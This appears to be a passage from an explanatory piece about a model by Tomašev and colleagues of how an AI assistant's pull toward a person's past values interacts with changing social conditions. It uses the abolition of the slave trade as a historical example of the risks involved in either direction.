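In the model, a stronger pull always makes people worse off when conditions change steadily. This result follows largely from the assumption that the assistant can influence people's values only by drawing them toward the past. A real assistant might also introduce someone to a new argument. The model is more useful for showing how the delay depends on the assistant's influence and update speed.

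Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a person's values no longer suit current conditions, the assistant should weaken its pull toward its model of those values while updating the model faster. If it only weakens the pull, it can later draw the person back toward the outdated values. But the assistant would need to know which values suit the new conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signals.

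They also assume in their model that society is changing in the right direction. They admit that the model can't distinguish progress from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a pull toward older values might sometimes protect people. An assistant tied to British opinion in 1780 would have slowed the abolition of the slave trade, but one tied to opinion in 1850 would have slowed an attempt to revive the trade.

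The learner should therefore update its estimates of ordinary norms quickly and leave changes to basic rights to a slower, public process. It should also keep a record of minority objections, even when they hardly affect its estimate of what most people accept. If someone in 1780 had asked it about the slave trade, it could have reported that most governments considered the trade lawful and explained why abolitionists thought it was wrong.
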